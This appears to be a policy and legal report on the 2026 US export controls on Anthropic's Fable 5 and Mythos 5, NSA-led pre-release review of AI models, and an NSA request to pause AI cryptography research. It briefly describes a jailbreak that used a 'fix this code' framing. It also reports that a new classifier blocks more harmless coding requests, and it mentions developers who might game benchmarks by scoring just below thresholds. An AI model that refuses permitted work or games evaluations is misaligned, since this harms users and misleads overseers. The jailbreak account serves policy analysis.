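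The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Suspicion about China explains that better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

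Some observers suspected a third motive, revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers' models. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That claim is plausible, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. If true, it would justify singling out Mythos 5, but the case for treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5 depended on the jailbreak, and GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did.

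### The powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the export-control statute ECRA that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other is a BIS rule, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. It lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

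Under either provision, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting an item that export law covers.

### Whether a model is "technology"

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. ECRA's definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it fits each of the three differently.

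Weights fit best, because they are the model itself, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control limited to weights would have applied mainly to the company's foreign researchers, and Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

Some answers might also qualify. If Fable 5 told a user how to build an attack tool that export law already controls, the answer could be information necessary to develop a controlled item. An advantage of this theory is that the user actually receives the information. It would support blocking particular kinds of answer, but it could justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block them. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

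Lutnick's letter controlled "the Mythos or Fable models" themselves and did not rely on either theory. Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq (2026). Lutnick also did not identify the item whose development, production or use required the models.

Commerce could have used a more conventional tool, the temporary classification 0Y521, which BIS has for items it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent category. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish the technical features that worry the government, so that every developer would know which features are subject to control.

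### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed-export rule applies to a foreigner inside the United States only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives a text answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

BIS had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. It took this position in its 2009 opinion on rented computing and again in opinions in 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely having "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

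The essay suggests that the government would most likely reply by pointing to *distillation*, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek did this to its models. If a developer can reproduce much of what a model does from enough of its answers, access to those answers begins to resemble access to the technology.

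For ordinary software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A computer generates object code from the source code, and people can barely follow it, though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from it. A foreign programmer in California can therefore receive a complete working copy of a program as object code without that counting as a release. A Fable 5 user gets much less than that, so it would be odd to treat the user's access as a release.

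The comparison supports the case against the order only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For users abroad, the cloud opinions are the better argument. Distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so the risk of it is a reason to stop a customer who sends millions of prompts, but one answer to a Canadian programmer is hardly an export of the whole model.

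The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, as does WilmerHale in its note on rented chips. The inference is fair but not strong, because legislators sometimes write a bill just to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to show that the model is an item that export law covers.

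BIS's November rule on rented chips has a related weakness, but those chips had at least been exported at some point, whereas Anthropic's customers abroad received only text.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published technology and software. If giving people access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the letter. Nobody can download Fable 5, which suggests that the exception does not apply, but Commerce would have had to explain why access counted as a release under the controls but not under the exception.

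### Whether the order could cover every foreigner

The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies. Commerce could partly defend this by arguing that goods often reach forbidden buyers through unrestricted countries, and that an online account is easier to pass on than a shipment of chips. A Chinese intelligence officer could, for example, use an account opened in Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about military-intelligence users.

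But the firm found no precedent for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The rule refers to *specific* exports, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he feared. It is especially hard to see how the risk of diversion justified barring a French or Indian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

The emerging-technology section might support a broader order because it is not confined to the countries in the BIS rule, but it has a procedural problem. Four House members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that, in their reading, the section requires before the department identifies a technology as emerging. If they are right, Commerce could act overnight only for the countries in the BIS rule and needed more time for a broader order, even though its letter cited both powers.

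Legal experts disagreed about the order as a whole. Rozenshtein thought that, unlike the Pentagon's designation, it had a plausible legal framework, but he wrote before the letter became public and doubted that remote use was an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A judge would probably have upheld a rule against giving the weights to unlicensed foreign staff, but the ban on ordinary customers' use, which took the models offline, would have been much harder to defend.

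### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but chose to comply and negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for litigators, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Some of Legion's software developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its development work around the model, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

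Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also claimed that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

Legion was well placed to show how the order hurt an ordinary business, but less able to show whether Fable 5 was dangerous, because Anthropic and the government held that evidence. The judge never had to weigh either point because Legion dropped the case once Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, no court has decided whether access to a model is an export.

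### Twelve questions from the House

On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick, asking him to answer twelve questions by 26 June. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The first two questions concerned Commerce's legal authority and whether it had followed the required procedure. The members then asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the people who had prepared them. They asked whether other models, including those whose weights anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. In two questions about the disputed Friday, they asked when the government first raised its concerns and whether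 it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. In four more, they asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, restore public access or obtain a licence, and who would decide. In the last, they asked whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether Commerce would write a general rule.

No public reply from Lutnick is known. Another House member, Pramila Jayapal, later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, and he attributed the decision to BIS's own evaluation of the risks. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived late on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation that began after their conversation was very quick. Officials may have begun assessing Mythos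 earlier, given the dispute over its foreign users.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, and two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal. Commerce then lifted the controls in two steps.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
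| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved American institutions, while Anthropic negotiated access for others |

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick left Fable 5 under the original order. The stronger model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the worry was who could use it.

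Commerce did not abandon its legal theory. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the letter explicitly exempts "deemed exports" to the listed institutions' foreign staff. That exemption is necessary only if their use of the model would otherwise count as an export. On the same day, OpenAI released a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

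Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the arrangement. It promised designated agencies early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would help develop a voluntary standard for all frontier developers. Much of this extended existing cooperation, and it fitted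 the voluntary scheme in the president's order of 2 June. But Anthropic made these promises while its main new product was under a government ban, so they were arguably not fully voluntary.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one. The classifier also now stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a trade-off like this when she wrote that the weakness could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders.

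Researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though their opinion came only after 12 June. If they did think this of the *old* safeguards, the case for the order is weaker, because the department's own experts approved of protections that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

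Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and officials could agree on which ones were emergencies. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack or was easy to discover. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only a narrow task. It would score high on ease of discovery, because any programmer might type "fix this code" without intending a jailbreak.

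Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", and did not tie that decision to this scale. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion, notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public, so a customer deciding whether to build on Fable 5 cannot tell what would count as a breach.

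## Government review of models before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, but OpenAI restricted a new model at officials' request before the end of June, and in December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

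### Testing before the order

The government was already testing unreleased models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see what the underlying model could do.

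The White House was meanwhile drafting an order that would give security agencies a larger role in reviewing models. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that, according to a former official who had seen the draft, earlier testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and officials now felt ready to examine models themselves. The draft gave them 90 days to examine a model before its public release. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due to take place, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

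The order Trump signed in June allows 30 days for government testing before release. David Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that he called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. That is true only if the government can run its tests alongside the company's own final checks. A developer whose model is otherwise ready for release would still be delayed by up to a month.

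### The text of the order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, led the group.

The first was a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The benchmarks test only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

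The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a company ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access if it is, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model before everyone else.

Under the order, the government gets early access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, and the public gets it after that. Many news stories instead described the early access as lasting up to 30 days before public release. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

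Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on section 3. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c).

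A company also can't opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies could decline the program but not the label "covered frontier model", which the NSA would apply using a benchmark they could neither see nor contest. In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, but it can test a released one as any other customer could. The label has no legal effect of its own, but it would give the Commerce Department a finding to cite in an export-control letter.

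### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The government asked for its first delay before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

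OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to have officials vet its customers one by one. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, which leaves open whether officials could reject a company.

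A person familiar with the request told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's results partly support this account. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the strongest version, Sol, performed about as well as the early version of Mythos while generating a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and rated it below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

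OpenAI said it had also spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. All of this was the company's description of its own product, and the best reason for the government to run tests is to check such claims.

CAISI did the extra testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted launch.

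Axios' account of the clearance mentions no flaw that the testers found and no change that OpenAI made as a result. CAISI may have found something and not disclosed it, or it may have confirmed that the safeguards worked, which would also have been useful to know. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the release any safer. The downside is easier to see, though 13 days is not long. OpenAI objected mainly to the precedent, writing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend networks.

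### A release under the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time. The official would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, and most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

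The best account is Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), which, together with the order, gives a rough picture of how a release would go.

The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and the NSA's director decides using classified benchmarks. Companies with less advanced models probably won't be covered.

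Officials encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This makes the tests more relevant, since a developer may change a model's safeguards until release. But the government then sees the model when a serious problem is most expensive to fix.

During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Fortune (2026) took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that reading is correct, the limit on access could be the most burdensome part of the scheme, because engineers normally spend the last weeks before a launch testing the model and fixing the problems they find. Several offices take part in the review, but Axios does not identify one that makes the final decision.

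The company then gives the model to trusted partners and later to the public. It is unclear who the partners will be or whether they can include allied governments. The order does not require the company to wait for a favourable result, and it does not let officials block the release if the result is bad. They would need another power, such as export controls, to do so.

The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and officials share assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that its model is covered without learning how it scored. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the framework or to keep it secret, and officials chose not to release it.

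### Why open models are exempt

The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. This is odd if the purpose is to catch dangerous models in time, because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. On the day officials told developers about it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted American open models to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The strongest open models also come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so a review would mostly have burdened their American competitors.

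Some developers of open models were still unhappy, telling Fortune that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". That would work against the administration's effort to promote open models, but it depends on companies advertising a review whose results they may not be allowed to describe.

### CAISI loses its public role

The June order doesn't mention CAISI. Commerce's only role is as one of the departments the lead agencies consult, through the head of the standards institute that includes CAISI. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. According to the story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House had also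 made CAISI take down its May announcement of the new testing agreements.

Officials had been arguing about this for months. In May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order favored Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Sacks worried that overzealous testing, whoever did it, would slow companies down.

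In April, the White House had forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting.

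OpenAI lobbied to keep CAISI strong. Developers had reason to prefer CAISI to the NSA because they knew its staff and because it was a civilian agency that could share its findings with them and with other researchers.

Republican senator Ted Budd made a broader case for publication in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI had published reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and Budd argued that such reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His example is a good one, since the government gains little by hiding flaws in a Chinese model that anyone can download and test.

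CAISI went on testing models, including GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, after it had stopped publishing.

### The NSA as tester and customer

The case for putting the NSA in charge is its expertise. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend U.S. military networks, so they know better than a standards institute what a capable attacker would do with a new model. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the strongest models by attacking them.

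At a conference in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't show that the review scheme was fully running.

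The NSA also wants these models for its own work. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency briefly lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it in June.

Reviewing models before release gives the NSA a conflict of interest. If a model is very good at finding unknown software flaws, the agency may want to exploit those flaws before the model's release lets the public, including foreign software makers, find and repair them. The agency would therefore benefit from a longer review. There is no evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason, but the secrecy of the review would make such a delay hard to detect.

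In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the related criticism that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake, because the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would keep the final decision. The assessment would add a step to a 30-day review, but it would let outside experts check the NSA's work without making the tests public.

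VandeHei's December report suggests that the NSA plays a larger role than officials admit. He wrote that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, "like a secret regulatory regime". His article, which approves of the government's approach, is mainly about a request that companies pause some cryptography research.

His statement that the administration "rejected or pulled back several models" deserves some caution, because he names no model, company or date and doesn't explain what rejection means in a voluntary scheme. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 could account for some of the cases, and all three were public knowledge by July. But he describes a hidden practice, which suggests he had others in mind. If so, some developers have changed or shelved models at the government's request without telling their customers.

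### Whether a company can refuse

When Axios reported that OpenAI had received approval for a release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

That is an accurate description of the June order. Companies had also let CAISI test their models for nearly two years before the government used export controls on a model, so they evidently see some benefit in cooperating. OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before the order against Anthropic. OpenAI described its restricted launch as a short-term step and the best path to a wide release.

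Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw Fable 5 and received a binding order the same day. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still offline, so Altman would have known that refusing could lead to an order. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI's limits, which the company called voluntary, with the order Anthropic had to follow.

The August framework is voluntary, so a developer keeps the right to release its model and fight any order in court. A company willing to sue might win, since the legal case for treating access to a model as an export is weak. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, therefore went a little too far when he told Semafor that the framework was a "de facto licensing regime." But developers under the framework lack the protections of a licensing system, in which the authority has to publish its criteria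 and give reasons for a refusal, and an applicant can usually appeal.

The review is legally voluntary, but for the largest developers it is close to compulsory in practice. A developer that challenged the government in court would probably lose a great deal of money before a judge ruled, because a case takes months and a new model may be out of date by then. A company with many foreign customers therefore has good reason to agree to almost any request that would cost it less than a few months of sales.

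### The case for secrecy, and against it

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which abilities the NSA fears most, and might reveal unpatched software flaws. Developers could also train their models to do well on it, or to score just below the threshold. Companies will show the government more of an unreleased product if they trust officials to protect their trade secrets. According to Semafor, early testing also gives the government a head start on cyber-attack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

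The same article gave the most common objection, that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods. The comparison is imperfect, because a list of a model's best hacking techniques could help an attacker, while a drug regulator's published methods don't help anyone make poison. But the comparison is still a good argument against keeping the procedure secret, since an enemy learns almost nothing useful from the definition of a state-of-the-art model, the rules on employees' access or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

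Industry sources told Semafor that firms left out of the briefings might not join because they knew too little about the scheme. The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a bank or software company with early access to a powerful model can repair its systems and improve its products before its competitors do. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria. Officials could publish both the criteria and the framework while keeping every benchmark classified.

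Secrecy also requires the public to trust the people in charge. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration had undermined that trust by gutting agencies, contradicting itself on AI regulation and remaining open to outside interests. Semafor suspected that officials simply had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe.

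### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, accept external audits and regularly discuss safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described the arrangement as self-policing.

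The accord could fill some gaps in the August framework. An external auditor could examine a company's safety work year-round, whereas the government reviews one model for up to 30 days and focuses on hacking. The accord's value depends on who the auditors are, what they may see and whether they can publish it. Neither news account covers these points or mentions a penalty for breaking the agreement. Some members of Congress want to make audits mandatory. For now, a company that publicly promised an audit and then avoided it might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

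### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August and therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton.

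Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs of the Force: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. No one from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is among the leaders.

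The White House has released few details, so the charter is known mainly from press reports. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its subjects include threats to banking, energy, transport, farming and water supplies, as well as biological risks that the June order left out. It must also consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm excessive regulation could do.

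Two House Democrats criticised the plan. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Clayton has said he expects rules to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. Those regulators, however, have statutory authority and can penalise banks that do not cooperate.

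The charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This suggests further use of the powers the administration has already applied to AI. But the charter also reportedly raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past their models' safeguards. Congress could create that requirement, or the president might try to impose it through the Defense Production Act, as Biden did with his 2023 reporting order.

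## The NSA's request to pause AI research on cryptography

In the second half of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked developers to pause research on using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. The request went further than export orders and pre-release reviews, which apply to models that a company sells or plans to sell. No known law required the developers to agree.

### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, explains in Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* that almost every digital connection now uses it, such as those between two banks or between a phone and its apps. A related method, the digital signature, proves that a software update comes from its maker.

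These systems rely on problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used, depends on multiplying two prime numbers. Anyone can work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233, but someone who starts with 3,233 has to search for the two primes. RSA commonly uses numbers of 617 digits, which today's computers can't factor in a useful time by any publicly known method, though nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist.

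A shortcut matters much more than a faster computer. The government's standards institute, NIST, rates the work of breaking a 617-digit RSA key at roughly 2^112 operations. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone found a method that halved the exponent, and ran both methods on a machine doing 10^18 operations per second:

2^112 operations ÷ 10^18 per second ≈ 5×10^15 seconds, or about 165 million years

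2^56 operations ÷ 10^18 per second ≈ 0.07 seconds

A company can patch a flaw in its own software, but a shortcut for solving a mathematical problem weakens every system whose encryption relies on that problem, and the only remedy is to replace the encryption everywhere. Tom's Guide's *Are your iPhone messages and bank accounts still safe?* explains that spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, so replacing the encryption comes too late for some data.

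In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards for a replacement, *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics and should withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to it, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

### From July to December 2026

Anthropic published the first results on 28 July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

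VandeHei, who names no sources, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The developers and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

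Rumours spread in late November after Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were holding back major discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The main attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. The companies had reported other findings privately, but many people assumed that the lattice work was the discovery behind the rumours.

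On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national-security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that evening. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

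According to a New York Times story the next day, the NSA wanted both OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. The Financial Times reported that the request followed a discovery separate from the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

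In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

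Named officials and both companies confirm the discoveries and the private reports to the government. Only unnamed sources describe the request to pause, its terms, and Google's part in the disclosures. The NSA probably did make the request, since several news organisations reported it and the companies did not deny it two days later.

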